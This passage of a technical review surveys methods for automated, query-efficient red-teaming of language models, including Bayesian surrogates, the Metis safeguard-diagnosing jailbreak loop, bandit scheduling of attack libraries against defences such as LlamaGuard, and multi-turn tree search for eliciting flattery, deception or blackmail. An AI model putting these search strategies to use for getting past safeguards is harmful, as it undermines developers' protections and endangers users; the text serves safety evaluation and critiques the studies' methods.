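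The surrogate is a Gaussian process. It describes each unknown score by a bell curve, with a mean for the best guess and a standard deviation for the uncertainty. A separate language model turns each message into a list of numbers, arranged so that messages with similar meanings get similar numbers, and the Gaussian process assumes that similar messages get similar scores. If m is the score expected before any testing, X the messages tested so far and y their scores, the new best guess for a message x is

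m(x) + k(x, X) × K⁻¹ × (y − m(X))

The last bracket contains the differences between the observed and expected scores. The function k measures how similar x is to each tested message, and K holds the similarities of the tested messages to each other, so that near-duplicates don't count twice. When a tested message scores higher or lower than expected, the predictions for very similar messages shift by most of the difference, and those for dissimilar messages hardly change.

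For example, suppose the expected score is −0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the only message tested scored 0.3. If a new message has a correlation of 0.8 with it, the best guess for the new message's score is −0.5 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.14, and the standard deviation falls to 0.3. If the correlation is 0.1, the best guess is −0.42, and the standard deviation stays near 0.5.

Expected improvement combines the guess and the uncertainty into one number. It is the average amount by which a message would beat a reference score, counting any shortfall as zero:

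EI(x) = E[max(f(x) − f⁺, 0)]

In ordinary Bayesian optimisation, the reference f⁺ is the best score so far, because the aim is to find a single maximum. A red team wants many different failures, so Lee and colleagues cap each past score at 0, the threshold for failure. A new failure then counts as an improvement even if an earlier one scored higher. Without the penalty, the expected improvement in the example is 0.20 for the similar message and 0.06 for the dissimilar one. The dissimilar message has some expected improvement because its score is so uncertain.

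The similar message may be almost a copy of the one that already worked. The full objective therefore subtracts a multiple of Self-BLEU, a measure of how many words and phrases a set of texts share. The program adjusts the multiple during the search to keep the failures as varied as the tester requires. A second version also replaces single words in messages, which lets the search leave the original pool.

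Lee and colleagues allowed 20,000 queries to the chatbot BlenderBot-3B. The table gives the percentage of queries that drew an offensive reply. "Ranked" means sending the messages that a classifier rated most offensive. In the last two columns, the surrogate also takes that rating as an input.

| Pool of messages | Random | Surrogate | Ranked | Surrogate with ratings | Surrogate with ratings and edits |
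|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated by Bloom | 0.8 | 10.3 | 7.8 | 12.4 | 41.2 |
| Generated by OPT-66B | 4.2 | 11.4 | 41.5 | 52.5 | 72.3 |
| ConvAI2 | 1.1 | 4.3 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 45.0 |
| Empathetic Dialogues | 2.8 | 7.0 | 6.5 | 7.2 | 40.2 |
| Bot Adversarial Dialogue | 25.2 | 50.2 | 57.2 | 57.5 | 66.4 |

On the Bloom pool, random choice needed about 125 queries per failure, while the best version of the method needed about 2.4. The method did much better than random choice everywhere, but simple ranking did about as well as the surrogate on ConvAI2 and Bot Adversarial Dialogue. But when the team asked GPT-3 to continue 10,000 openings, ranking drew toxic text less often than random choice did (24.0% against 34.1%), while the surrogate with ratings reached 59.1%. Against two chatbots based on GPT-3.5, with 5,000 queries each, the basic surrogate raised the rate from 35.5% to 76.3% on one and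 from 10.7% to 40.4% on the other.

In the BlenderBot tests, the classifier scored the tester's message together with the reply, so an offensive message could raise the score even if the reply was harmless. A search for high scores would favour such messages. When the team removed every message that the classifier labelled offensive, the best version reached 15.6% on the Bloom pool and 21.2% on ConvAI2. These rates were less than half its earlier ones, but still far above the 0.6% and 0.8% for random choice.

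Bayesian red teaming was efficient for 2023, when competing methods needed the target's replies to the whole pool of up to a million messages. PAIR has a far smaller limit of 90 queries per goal, although it tries to elicit one particular forbidden answer, while Bayesian red teaming counts any offensive reply as a success. With 90 queries, a surrogate model that starts with no data would use a large share of them on the initial random sample.

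### Surrogates that learn from other models

*ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) addresses this slow start by fitting a Gaussian process to other models' results before sending the target any questions. If earlier models that got question 7 wrong also tended to get question 40 wrong, a wrong answer from the target on question 7 raises its predicted chance of failing question 40.

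To choose each query, the method keeps only the inputs that are likely to fail according to the surrogate, then picks the one whose score is most uncertain. In a test with 100 queries, Gemini 2.5 Flash incorrectly answered 48% of the reasoning questions chosen this way, compared with 17.3% of randomly chosen ones. For mathematics problems the rates were 30% and 7%, and the first failure came after four queries instead of about twelve.

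In another version, a language model writes new questions based on those the surrogate picks out. In mathematics, this guidance raised the failure rate from 7.3% to between 20.7% and 31.3%. On general reasoning, questions written without guidance already had a failure rate of 30.3%, and one guided variant reached only 26%, even though Huang and colleagues describe their methods as consistently better. All of these failures were wrong answers, not broken safeguards. Models that share gaps in their knowledge do not necessarily share weaknesses in their filters, so the method may work less well for jailbreaks.

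When the team estimated a target's overall failure rate with a surrogate trained on past results from dissimilar models, the error grew by up to 100 times. The team therefore groups models by their results on other tests, and makes no estimate if the target's group has fewer than three members. An outside tester facing an entirely new product would first have to use queries to find out which group it belongs to.

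*Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) reports related problems in the simulated testing of driving and robot systems, where a proxy that takes fewer resources to run helps to predict the target's failures. A rival method that treated every failure of the proxy as a failure of the target missed the failures that only the target had. Another rival, based on Gaussian processes, was already doing worse by the 170th evaluation because such models become hard to fit as data accumulates. Lee and colleagues had avoided this problem by fitting their model to a small, varied subset of the record.

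All these methods depend on similar inputs having similar outcomes. Broadwater and Broadwater tested this by taking prompts that had shown no failure in five replies and ranking them by how likely they seemed to fail, using only their wording and the results for other prompts. For Qwen, 40.8% of the top tenth later failed, 2.54 times the average. Ranking prompts only by their similarity to known failures did nearly as well, at 2.40 times the average. For Gemma, the full ranking reached 1.87 times the average. So failures cluster, but finding the clusters took more than 28,000 replies per model. Clustering is also probably weaker for jailbreaks, where a small change of wording can turn a refusal into compliance.

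### Hypotheses in words

With ten or twenty queries, a tester has too few scores to fit a surrogate from scratch. But each reply may be a whole paragraph, and a language model can read it, propose a reason for the refusal and plan the next message accordingly. The language model's training supplies the knowledge that a surrogate would have to gain from data.

*Metis* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), presented at ICML, models the attack as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) whose hidden state contains the target's safeguards. On each turn, a language model writes a diagnosis of what the safeguards seem to be, then a general strategy, then the next message. A second language model scores the target's reply from 0 to 10, justifies the score and suggests an improvement. The loop ends when the score reaches 10 or after five turns.

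On HarmBench, a standard list of goals, Metis succeeded on an average of 89.2% of goals across ten targets, compared with 82% for the best rival. Its success rate was lowest against OpenAI's o1 (76%) and GPT-5-chat (78%), and reached 100% against Grok-3. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, it was 90% on HarmBench but 48% on a second list, AdvBench. All the targets date from 2025 or earlier. Zhou and colleagues attribute the results to diagnosing each target's safeguards.

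The speed of the attacks counts against part of that explanation. On the five targets for which the paper gives query counts, successful attacks took between 1.5 and 2.3 queries on average. The average for o1 was 1.52. Any success that didn't come on the first query took at least two, so at least 48% of the successes against o1 must have come on the first. The tester wrote that query before seeing any reply from the target, so it couldn't have diagnosed a weakness from the replies.

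The paper also tested the system with parts removed or exchanged. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Version of Metis | Llama-3-8B | Claude 3.7 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 88 | 86 | 93 |
| Without the tester's written reasoning | 82 | 66 | 74 |
| With the evaluator's feedback reduced | 86 | 46 | 72 |
| DeepSeek-R1 as tester, GPT-4o as evaluator | 86 | 84 | 92 |
| DeepSeek-R1 in both roles | 88 | 86 | 93 |
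| DeepSeek-R1 as tester, GPT-5-chat as evaluator | 54 | 36 | 72 |

The headline results most likely come from DeepSeek-R1 evaluating its own attacks, unless the paper has mislabelled the rows, although the setup description names DeepSeek-R1 as the tester and GPT-4o as the evaluator. The full system's scores match the row with DeepSeek-R1 in both roles and differ from the GPT-4o row by one or two points. A separate cost comparison, which the paper says used DeepSeek-R1 for every role, also repeats the main success rates for all five of its targets.

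The difference in the scores is small, but the evaluator also decides which attempts succeed, by giving them a score of 10, so changing the evaluator changes both the advice and the standard for success. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the evaluator's reasoning ability limits the system. The results for GPT-5-chat fit that conclusion poorly. It performed as well as DeepSeek-R1 or better as the tester, but when it was the evaluator, the success rate for Claude 3.7 fell to 36%. It may have given worse advice or just awarded fewer tens. Separating the two effects would require one independent judge to score the replies from every version.

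### Whether a written hypothesis is a belief

Zhou and colleagues call the diagnosis a belief state and write it as P(D | Hₜ), the probability of safeguards D given the history Hₜ. They describe it as qualitative, and like DREAM's store of facts, it contains no computed probabilities. Their algorithm starts from a uniform distribution over the possible safeguards, but there is no list of those safeguards, so the distribution is undefined. After each reply, a language model reads the history and writes a new paragraph stating the updated diagnosis.

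A paragraph might still work as a rough belief if its claims were usually true and its confidence matched how often they were true. The paper's main evidence is the fall from 86% to 46% on Claude 3.7 when the evaluator's feedback is reduced. On Llama-3-8B, the fall was only two points. The larger fall shows that detailed feedback helps the search on Claude 3.7, but it does not show that the diagnoses are correct. The evaluator is given the goal and the reply, but not the safeguards, and its advice can be useful without any theory of the safeguards, for instance by pointing out which part of the request remains unanswered.

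Removing the tester's written reasoning tests the hypotheses more directly, and it lowered the rate on Claude 3.7 from 86% to 66%. But the reasoning includes the strategy as well as the diagnosis, and language models often do better when they plan before they write. A false diagnosis can also lead to a successful attack. For example, the tester might blame a keyword filter and rewrite the whole message. If the new wording also makes the request look more innocent, a model that had been refusing because of the apparent intent might comply, and the record would seem to confirm a filter that doesn't exist.

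Zhou and colleagues also found that Metis uses different strategies for the same goal on different targets, and they treat this as a sign that it has identified each target's safeguards. Random variation alone would produce some difference, so the difference between targets needs to be compared with the difference between two separate runs against the same target.

*The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (2026) defines a good diagnosis more modestly. A critic explains what blocked an attempt, a proposer writes the next one, and a critic is better if it leads the same proposer to more successes. In some runs the target acts as critic, within the session where the attempt failed. This definition is enough for a tester used only to find failures, but it does not require the explanation to be true. Developers need a true explanation to repair the right safeguard, and Zhou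 and colleagues recommend their written diagnoses to safety engineers for that kind of insight.

An experimenter could check the diagnoses on targets whose safeguards are known. They could build eight such targets from one open model by independently switching on or off an input filter, a rule in the system prompt and an output filter. All eight should return the same message when they refuse. After every reply, the tester would state how probable it is that each safeguard is present.

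The experimenter could then score these statements with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the truth (1 if the safeguard is present, 0 if it is absent). A tester that always answers 0.5 scores 0.25, and one that is 90% sure of a filter that isn't there scores 0.81. If the written hypotheses track the safeguards, the average score should fall below 0.25 and keep falling as replies come in. Safeguards that the tester rates at 80% should be present about 80% of the time. A program given the rate at which each combination of safeguards refuses each query could compute the exact probabilities from the same replies, which would show how much the tester could have learned from them.

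An experimenter could also test whether the content of the diagnosis matters to the search by replacing it with one written about a different target and leaving everything else unchanged. If the success rate did not fall, the gain from writing hypotheses would have to come from something other than knowledge of the target's safeguards.

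## Choosing among known attacks with few attempts

Researchers have published dozens of attack methods, and a tester with a collection of them can choose which one to try next without knowing why the last one failed. But the tester doesn't know how often each attack works on this target.

Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after "one-armed bandit", an old name for a slot machine. A gambler with a limited number of coins faces several machines that pay out at different, unknown rates, and must choose a machine for each coin. In red-teaming, each machine is an attack, and a payout is a successful attempt.

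The usual measure of a bandit policy is its regret. If μ* is the success rate of the best option, and Xₜ is 1 when attempt t succeeds and 0 when it doesn't, the regret after T attempts is

R(T) = T × μ* − E[X₁ + X₂ + … + X_T]

This is the number of successes the tester can expect to lose because it didn't know the best option from the start.

To keep regret low, the tester has to balance exploration (trying attacks it knows little about) against exploitation (repeating the attack with the best record). With few attempts, these records are unreliable. Suppose one attack works 30% of the time and another 10%. After three attempts with each, the better attack has more successes only 53% of the time. They tie 36% of the time, and the worse attack leads the other 11%.

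A simple policy called epsilon-greedy usually picks the attack with the best record but sometimes picks one at random. Another, the upper confidence bound (UCB), picks the attack with the highest plausible success rate, which favours attacks with few attempts so far. Ziakas, Loo and colleagues (2025) tested both policies in *Red-Bandit*. They trained ten versions of a small language model to write attacks in ten styles, such as slang or role play, and used the policy to choose a style for each attempt.

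Against GPT-4o, now an old model, UCB succeeded on 29.8% of goals with one attempt, compared with 48.2% for a method that reused prompts developed on another model. With ten attempts, UCB succeeded on 93.3% and the other method on 82.4%. Ziakas and colleagues attribute this pattern to the attempts UCB uses for exploring. But ten attempts are enough to try every style once, so variety alone could explain much of UCB's lead at ten attempts. All these rates are probably too high, because any reply without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success.

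### One update and one draw

Thompson sampling uses chance to decide when to explore. For each attack, the tester represents their belief about its success rate as a Beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Each success adds 1 to α, and each failure adds 1 to β. The average of the curve is α ÷ (α + β). Before each choice, the tester draws one random number from every attack's curve and picks the attack with the highest number.

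*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) sets the starting counts from an attack's past success rate p:

α = 5p + 1 and β = 5(1 − p) + 1

Suppose attack A worked 60% of the time in the past and attack B 20%. A starts with α = 4 and β = 3, an average of 0.57, and B starts with α = 2 and β = 5, an average of 0.29. If the tester draws 0.41 for A and 0.47 for B, it tries B first despite B's worse record. B gets the higher draw 12% of the time.

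If the tester tries A and it fails, A's β rises to 4 and its average falls to 0.50. The chance that B's next draw is higher than A's rises to 18%. A tester that always chose the higher average would switch to B only after A failed eight times in a row.

The 5 in the formulas gives the past record the weight of five new attempts, although the past rates come from tests on 50 requests. This low weight lets new results quickly outweigh an outdated record.

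### Thirty attacks in four different orders

The experiment in *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* used 30 published attacks and 100 harmful requests. For each request, the tester put the attacks in order and ran them one by one until one succeeded or five had failed. At least one of the attacks can retry on its own, so five attempts may take more than five queries. The team compared four ways of choosing the order:

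- The historical ranking sorts the attacks by their success rates on 50 other requests.
- In the language-model ranking, GPT-4o sorts the attacks separately for each request. It sees the historical rates and descriptions of the attacks and the target.
- Thompson sampling starts from the historical rates and updates them after each request.
- The combined method adjusts GPT-4o's ranking according to the results so far.

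The order never changed while the tester was working on a request. A failure could only affect the order for later requests.

The targets were DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemma-4-26B and GPT-5.2. The team also tested GPT-5.2 with three added defences. Backtranslation uses the model's reply to work out what the user was really asking for. SmoothLLM runs the model on several slightly altered copies of the prompt and combines the results. LlamaGuard is a classifier that looks for harmful content in prompts and replies.

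The table gives the percentage of requests on which the tester succeeded, first with one attempt and then within five.

| Target | Historical ranking | Language-model ranking | Thompson sampling | Combined method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 92 / 99 | 92 / 99 | 86.2 / 99 | 92 / 99 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 59 / 90 | 59 / 90 | 49.8 / 87 | 55 / 90 |
| GPT-5.2 | 36 / 77 | 39 / 79 | 43.2 / 77.6 | 44 / 79.8 |
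| GPT-5.2 with Backtranslation | 12 / 62 | 31 / 67 | 25.4 / 62.2 | 39 / 67 |
| GPT-5.2 with SmoothLLM | 27 / 51 | 27 / 54 | 26.2 / 54.8 | 27.6 / 55 |
| GPT-5.2 with LlamaGuard | 3 / 19 | 5 / 28 | 5.4 / 25.4 | 14 / 34.6 |

On GPT-5.2 without added defences, feedback raised first-attempt success from 36% to 43.2% with Thompson sampling and to 44% with the combined method. Within five attempts, the gap between Thompson sampling and the historical ranking almost disappeared, because a good attack ranked third or fourth was still tried. With 100 requests, a rate near 40% has a standard error of about five points, so gaps of two or three points in the table mean little.

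On Gemma, Thompson sampling did worse than the historical ranking, with 49.8% against 59% on the first attempt. The historical ranking already put a good attack first, and the random draws sometimes moved it below worse ones. The same happened on DeepSeek.

Thompson sampling also depends on the order of the requests, since early results affect its later choices. Across five different orders, its success rate within five attempts varied by 2 to 8 points, while the combined method's varied by at most 2.

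The tester has at most five attempts per request, but it carries what it learns from one request to the next. On GPT-5.2, Thompson sampling used an average of 2.53 attempts per request, so by the end it had results from about 250 attempts. A tester with 20 queries in total would have to rely almost entirely on the historical rates.

### When past success rates stop applying

Adding LlamaGuard to GPT-5.2 cut the historical ranking's success rate within five attempts from 77% to 19%. Most of that fall may reflect the target's better protection. At least 15.6 points of it came from running the attacks in a bad order, since the combined method reached 34.6% with the same attacks on the same target. The attack that ranked first historically dropped out of the top ten, and the one that ranked seventh became the best.

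Against the Backtranslation defence, GPT-4o's ranking raised first-attempt success from 12% to 31% before the tester had any feedback. GPT-4o's instructions described the target model but not the defence, so GPT-4o couldn't have picked attacks to suit Backtranslation. The gain more likely came from putting different attacks first for different requests, while the historical ranking always put the same attack first, and that attack no longer worked.

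The combined method gives each attack a score based on its place in GPT-4o's ranking and its record so far:

score = (31 − place) + ln[(1 + successes) ÷ (1 + failures)]

An attack that has failed in all 19 attempts loses 3 points, which lowers it by about three places. This correction works if GPT-4o's ranking is roughly right, but it is too small to fix a bad one. When the team withheld the historical rates, the combined method's first-attempt success on DeepSeek fell to 47%, the same as GPT-4o's ranking alone. Thompson sampling, which also started without the rates, reached 78%. On GPT-5.2, Thompson sampling reached 40% and the combined method 32%.

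Removing the historical rates turns the historical ranking into a random order, and first-attempt success on GPT-5.2 fell from 36% to 5%. This drop probably misstates how much the historical rates help, because the team seems to have used one random order for all requests. On DeepSeek, the random order succeeded on 15% of requests with one attempt and on 72% within three. If each request had its own random order, each position would succeed about equally often, and three attempts would succeed on at most about 45% of requests. The result therefore depends heavily on which attacks happened to come first.

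Success rates can also go out of date during a search, for instance if the provider updates a filter. A tester that expects this can shrink its old counts by multiplying both α and β by, say, 0.95 after each attempt, so that roughly the last 20 attempts dominate. None of the four methods does this, so they give the first result as much weight as the latest.

The combined method saves attempts but not tokens. On undefended GPT-5.2, GPT-4o read and wrote about 11,900 tokens per request to rank the attacks, while the attacks used about 2,400. About 90% of GPT-4o's input was the same every time, so it could be cached, and providers usually charge less for cached input. Using extra tokens to save attempts makes sense for a tester whose account might be suspended after too many hostile queries, but much less sense for one testing its own model.

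### Too many combinations to count

Keeping a separate record for each attack works with 30 attacks but not with millions. In *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026), Zymet, Luo and colleagues at the bank Capital One pair 50,500 harmful requests with 13,311 tactics, which gives about 672 million combinations. They use a contextual bandit that, like the surrogate models described earlier, uses the result for one pair to update its predictions for similar pairs.

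In each trial, the program picks 500 pairs at random. A small neural network with about 2,200 weights takes a numerical summary of each pair's meaning and predicts the pair's score as a bell curve. The program draws a number from each curve and keeps the pair with the highest number, which is Thompson sampling again. A language model writes an attack based on that pair, a classifier judges the target's reply, and the program uses the result to update the network. The program never reuses a successful pair, so the bandit has to generalise to other pairs to do well.

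Zymet and colleagues ran 10,000 trials against each of three open models, with one setting that favoured exploration and another that favoured exploitation. The table gives the percentage of trials that succeeded.

| Target | Random pairs | More exploration | More exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 25.2 | 36.3 | 56.7 |
| Llama-3-70B | 8.8 | 15.5 | 45.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.3 | 24.7 | 55.8 |

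Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer* reports that the system more than doubled the success rate of random pairing, but it did so only in the setting that favours exploitation. On Llama-3-70B, that setting had five times as many successes as random pairing, but they covered only about a fifth more distinct requests (1,052 against 864). The setting that favours exploration covered 1,321 requests with about a third as many successes as the exploitation setting, so it would suit a team that wants to find many different weaknesses.

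The bandit chooses the request as well as the tactic, so it can raise its success rate by picking requests that the target answers easily. In another test, it had to use every request on the HarmBench list and could choose only the tactic. It succeeded on every request against Mistral-7B and on 93.4% against Llama-3-70B. But it had already trained for 10,000 trials on the same target, and it had up to 150 attempts per request.

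A bandit trained on Mistral-7B and then used on Llama-3-70B without further training succeeded in 25.4% of trials, almost three times the rate for random pairs. A tester with few queries could therefore explore on an open model, where many queries are possible, and save the limited ones for the real target. Zymet and colleagues tested this transfer only between two open models, so it may not work as well on a commercial product with its own filters.

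### CART, which chooses what kind of failure to look for

*CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026), a program developed at Microsoft Research, applies Thompson sampling to 12 kinds of failure, including prompt injection, false claims and excessive refusal. It first tests each category once. After that, it usually draws a number for each category from a Beta distribution based on the category's failures and passes so far, and picks the category with the highest number. A language model then writes a new test for that category, with instructions to make it different from recent ones, and the program adds the judge's verdict to the counts.

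In one run of 99 tests, the first round of 12 found nothing. The 13th test found a case in which the target built on an earlier falsehood. Of the 87 tests after the first round, 58 went to the two weakest categories.

Zhang and colleagues compared CART with sending a fixed set of test prompts unchanged. Every target with results for both methods failed more often under CART. In an experiment on Kimi K2.6, the fixed prompts caused failures 0% to 5.5% of the time, depending on the judge. CART caused failures 8.1% to 77% of the time, depending on which models wrote and judged the tests.

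This doesn't show that the bandit helped. The choice of model that wrote the tests accounted for 73.9% of the variation in CART's failure rates, and the choice of judge for 5.6%. The average failure rate was 57.8% when GPT-5.5 wrote the tests, and no more than 25.8% with any other writer. No model adapted the fixed prompts. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't isolate the effect of each component. They could test the bandit's effect by keeping the same writer and choosing the categories at random.

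A judge's mistakes also misdirect a bandit. If the judge wrongly flags harmless replies in one category, Thompson sampling will send more tests there and use up the budget on false alarms.

### One goal or many

A tester with several goals also has to decide whether to keep working on one after a failure or move on to the next. *More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a policy called reset-and-discard, in which the program tries each problem once, drops the ones it has solved, and repeats this with the rest. The paper compares this policy with working on each problem until it is solved.

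The argument for moving on to a new goal after a failed attempt is that the failure suggests the current goal is hard. Suppose half of all goals have a success probability of 0.5 per attempt and half have 0.02, and the tester can't tell which are which. The first attempt at any goal succeeds with probability 0.26. The chance of success on the next attempt at the same goal drops to 0.18 after one failure and 0.12 after two, while a new goal still has a 0.26 chance. A tester that kept trying each goal until it succeeded would need an average of 26 attempts per goal, because each hard goal would take about 50.

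Meir and colleagues prove that moving to the next problem after every attempt solves the most problems for a given budget, whatever the mix of easy and hard ones. The proof assumes that attempts are independent and that nobody knows the difficulties in advance. It also covers an imperfect judge, if the judge's false positive and false negative rates add up to less than 1.

A small Llama model solved 81% of a set of school mathematics problems when it made one attempt at each, compared with 34% when it used the same total number of attempts but kept trying each problem until it solved it. On a set of software repair tasks, reset-and-discard needed 17 to 36 times fewer attempts to solve the same number. A program can check the answers to these tasks. Meir and colleagues mention safety testing as a possible use but didn't try it.

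The proof assumes that each new attempt at a goal has the same chance of success as the last. This may not hold in red-teaming, because a tester can switch to a different attack or learn from a refusal. In *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming*, 36% of first attempts succeeded with the historical ranking on undefended GPT-5.2. The rate was between 26% and 35% for second and third attempts, and about 14% for fourth and fifth attempts. As a rough estimate, a tester with 100 attempts and plenty of requests would do slightly better by moving on after every failure, with 36 expected successes compared with 30 to 35 for up to three attempts per request.

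With Backtranslation, the historical ranking put a weak attack first. Only 12% of first attempts succeeded, compared with at least 22% of second and third attempts, so persisting with a request worked better than moving on after one attempt. Over 100 attempts, moving on each time would produce 12 successes, while making up to three attempts per request would produce 18 to 21. A tester that noticed the first attack failing across requests could do even better by starting with a different attack.

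The choice also depends on the purpose of the test. Spreading attempts suits a developer who wants to find as many different failures as possible, but not one who needs to know whether the target will help with a particular dangerous task, because successes on easier goals don't show whether it will.

### What the library leaves out

If none of the 30 attacks in the library works on a request, no order will succeed, however much feedback the tester collects. With LlamaGuard in place, the combined method failed on 65.4% of requests. For each of these, a working attack may have been ranked sixth or lower, or the library may not have had one. Running the other 25 attacks on each failed request would show which was true, but would use up the attempts that scheduling is supposed to save.

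Libraries of ingredients are less restrictive. Zymet and colleagues' program writes a new message for every trial, and CART writes new tests, so both can produce wording that nobody has tried. But both still start from known tactics or a fixed list of categories. For this reason, Zymet and colleagues see value in AutoDAN-Turbo, a rival method that develops its own tactics from scratch, even though it had lower success rates on HarmBench than their program.

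## Planning a conversation several turns ahead

A tester that treats each attack as complete in itself can miss failures that take a whole conversation to appear. *Value Probes*, by Jonathan Jao and Andrew Lampinen of Anthropic, lists flattery, strategic deception and blackmail among the behaviours that tend to surface only after several turns. To find them, a tester has to send messages that achieve nothing by themselves, so it needs a way to tell a useful first step from a wasted query.

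### Working backwards from the last reply

The earlier goal of getting an assistant to approve a wrong sum could take three turns. In the first, the user explains that their office rounds figures in an unusual way, and the assistant acknowledges this. In the second, the assistant applies the rule to one unimportant figure. In the third, it approves a total that is plainly wrong. A judge might score these replies 0, 0.1 and 0.8. A tester that always chose the message with the best immediate score would never send the opening message if any alternative scored above 0.

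A value function solves this by giving each turn credit for what it leads to. Jao and Lampinen use the Bellman equation, the standard tool for this in reinforcement learning:

V(s) = r(s) + γ × maxᵤ E[V(s′)]

Here s is the conversation so far, r(s) is the judge's score at that point, u is a possible next message, and s′ is the conversation after the target has replied to u. E is the average over the target's replies, which are partly random. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a score counts for 10% less with each turn of delay.

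The calculation starts at the end of the conversation and works backwards, which is why it is known as a backup:

| Turn | Judge's score | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0.82 = 0.738 |

Suppose the first reply to a different opening scores 0.3, and the next two score 0.1 and 0. This opening's value is 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.39. The opening whose first reply scored 0 has a higher value, so the tester should choose it.

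Because the equation adds up scores, it can also favour a conversation that is mildly bad throughout. Three replies that score 0.3 each give the first turn a value of 0.813, which is more than the serious conversation's 0.738, although nothing serious happens. Jao and Lampinen measure each audit by its highest single score, so their value function estimates something slightly different from what they report. A backup that took the larger of the current score and the discounted future value would match their measure better. It would give the serious conversation 0.648 at its first turn and the mild one 0.3.

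### Depth-first search and beam search

The backup depends on how each conversation continues, which the tester can only find out by using queries. The possible conversations form a tree that starts with an empty conversation and branches wherever the tester could send a different message or the target could give a different reply.

Depth-first search follows one branch at a time. When the conversation seems stuck, the tester rolls back by deleting one or more of the latest exchanges and tries another message from there. Rollback works on many programming interfaces because the tester sends the entire conversation with every query, so the target replies as if the deleted exchanges had never happened. Petri, an auditing tool that Jao and Lampinen describe as the de facto standard, searches this way. A language model plays the user and decides when to continue and when to roll back, and a judge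 scores the transcript afterwards.

Beam search follows several conversations at once. At each turn, the tester sends k alternative next messages in each of b conversations, scores the results and keeps the best b conversations. Over T turns, this takes b × k × T queries. A budget of 20 queries allows two conversations with two candidate messages each over five turns, or one conversation with two candidates per turn over ten turns. Following two conversations makes the tester less likely to get stuck in an unproductive one, but five turns are too few to find a failure that takes six to set up.

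Tree of Attacks (Mehrotra et al., 2023) was an early branching method. It extends PAIR's loop by writing several revisions of a prompt, dropping those that an evaluating model rates as weak, and revising the rest again. Each branch is a new draft of a single message, so the method searches over wordings and can't find failures that develop only over several turns.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Beam search spends the same number of queries on every turn. Monte Carlo tree search spends more on the branches that look promising. It repeats four steps:

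1. Selection: starting from the beginning of the conversation, follow the most promising branches to the edge of the tree.
2. Expansion: add a new message and the target's reply.
3. Simulation: continue the conversation for some turns without adding them to the tree.
4. Backpropagation: use the final score to update the average of every turn on the path.

The usual selection rule, which *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) gives, picks the message a with the highest value of

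Q(s, a) + c × √(ln N(s) ÷ N(s, a))

Q is the average result so far, N(s) is the number of visits to this point in the conversation, N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried the message, and c controls exploration. This is the upper confidence bound policy for choosing among attacks, applied at every branching point in the tree. Suppose the search has tried one opening six times with an average of 0.2 and another twice with an average of 0.1. With c = 0.5, they score 0.49 and 0.61, so the search tries the second opening next. With c = 0.1, they score 0.26 and 0.20, so it tries the first.

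A board-game program can simulate thousands of games on its own computer, but in red-teaming each simulated turn is normally another query to the target. *MUSE* (2025) applies the method to text conversations, and *LLaVAShield* (2025) to conversations that include images. In each round of *LLaVAShield*'s search, the tester adds one turn, continues for up to k more, and uses the judge's score for the last reply as the result. If k were 3, each round would take up to four queries, and fifty rounds up to 200.

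*Adaptive Distraction* (2025) uses a simpler search to find added context that makes a model answer questions wrongly. The search always expands the highest-valued prompt found so far, wherever it is in the tree, and lowers the value of deeper prompts to keep the search short.

### Stress-testing a language model that drives

In *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations*, Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues used tree search to test language models that choose a car's next move on a simulated highway. Their method is based on adaptive stress testing, which engineers had used to look for failures in self-driving cars and aircraft collision avoidance.

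The team froze the simulation at one moment and let the tester alter the description of the road that the driver received. The tester could choose from nine changes: ask for a cautious driving style, ask for an aggressive one, remove any of four kinds of sensor data, remove the worked examples, add noise, or shuffle the details. At least one kind of sensor data had to remain, which left 240 combinations. The tester asked the driver for five decisions for each combination it reached.

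One version of the search looked for uncertainty, measured by how much the five decisions varied. Another looked for decisions that would lead to a crash. After each change, the tester's reward was the increase in whichever measure the search used, so the rewards along a path add up to the final level. An early change therefore gets credit even if it causes trouble only in combination with a later one.

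Testing all 240 combinations at 20 moments would take 24,000 replies per model, which the team estimated could cost more than $100. They therefore compared nearly complete searches with partial ones that visited about 60 combinations each. The table gives the share of visited combinations in which the five decisions included at least three different actions. The searches in the table measured uncertainty by the entropy of the decisions.

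| Search | Llama 3.2 3B | Dolphin 3.0 8B | Qwen 3.0 8B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly complete | 61% | 53% | 24% | 46% |
| Partial, up to seven changes | 64% | 54% | 18% | 45% |
| Partial, up to five changes | 61% | 51% | 27% | 47% |

Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that partial searches can efficiently characterise a model. The shares are very similar, so about 60 combinations were enough to estimate how unstable each driver was. But a search that steered towards unstable combinations should have found a higher share of them than the nearly complete search did. Sixty combinations chosen at random would also have given an average of about 46%.

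The partial searches ran for only 64 or 100 rounds, which left little time to learn which of the nine first changes were promising. With Llama, more than half of all combinations were unstable, so the search had little room to improve on chance. It had more room with Qwen, but one partial search did worse than the nearly complete search and the other only slightly better. These results give a tester with few queries no reason to prefer tree search to a random sample.

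### Separating breadth from ranking

Jao and Lampinen tested beam search on conversations in a way that separates any benefit of following several conversations at once from any benefit of choosing well which ones to keep.

They looked for 18 behaviours in three sizes of Google's open model Gemma 3. Each beam search kept four conversations, tried two messages in each and ran for 12 turns, which makes 96 replies from the target. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the tester's messages in every version. The versions differed in how they chose the four conversations to keep:

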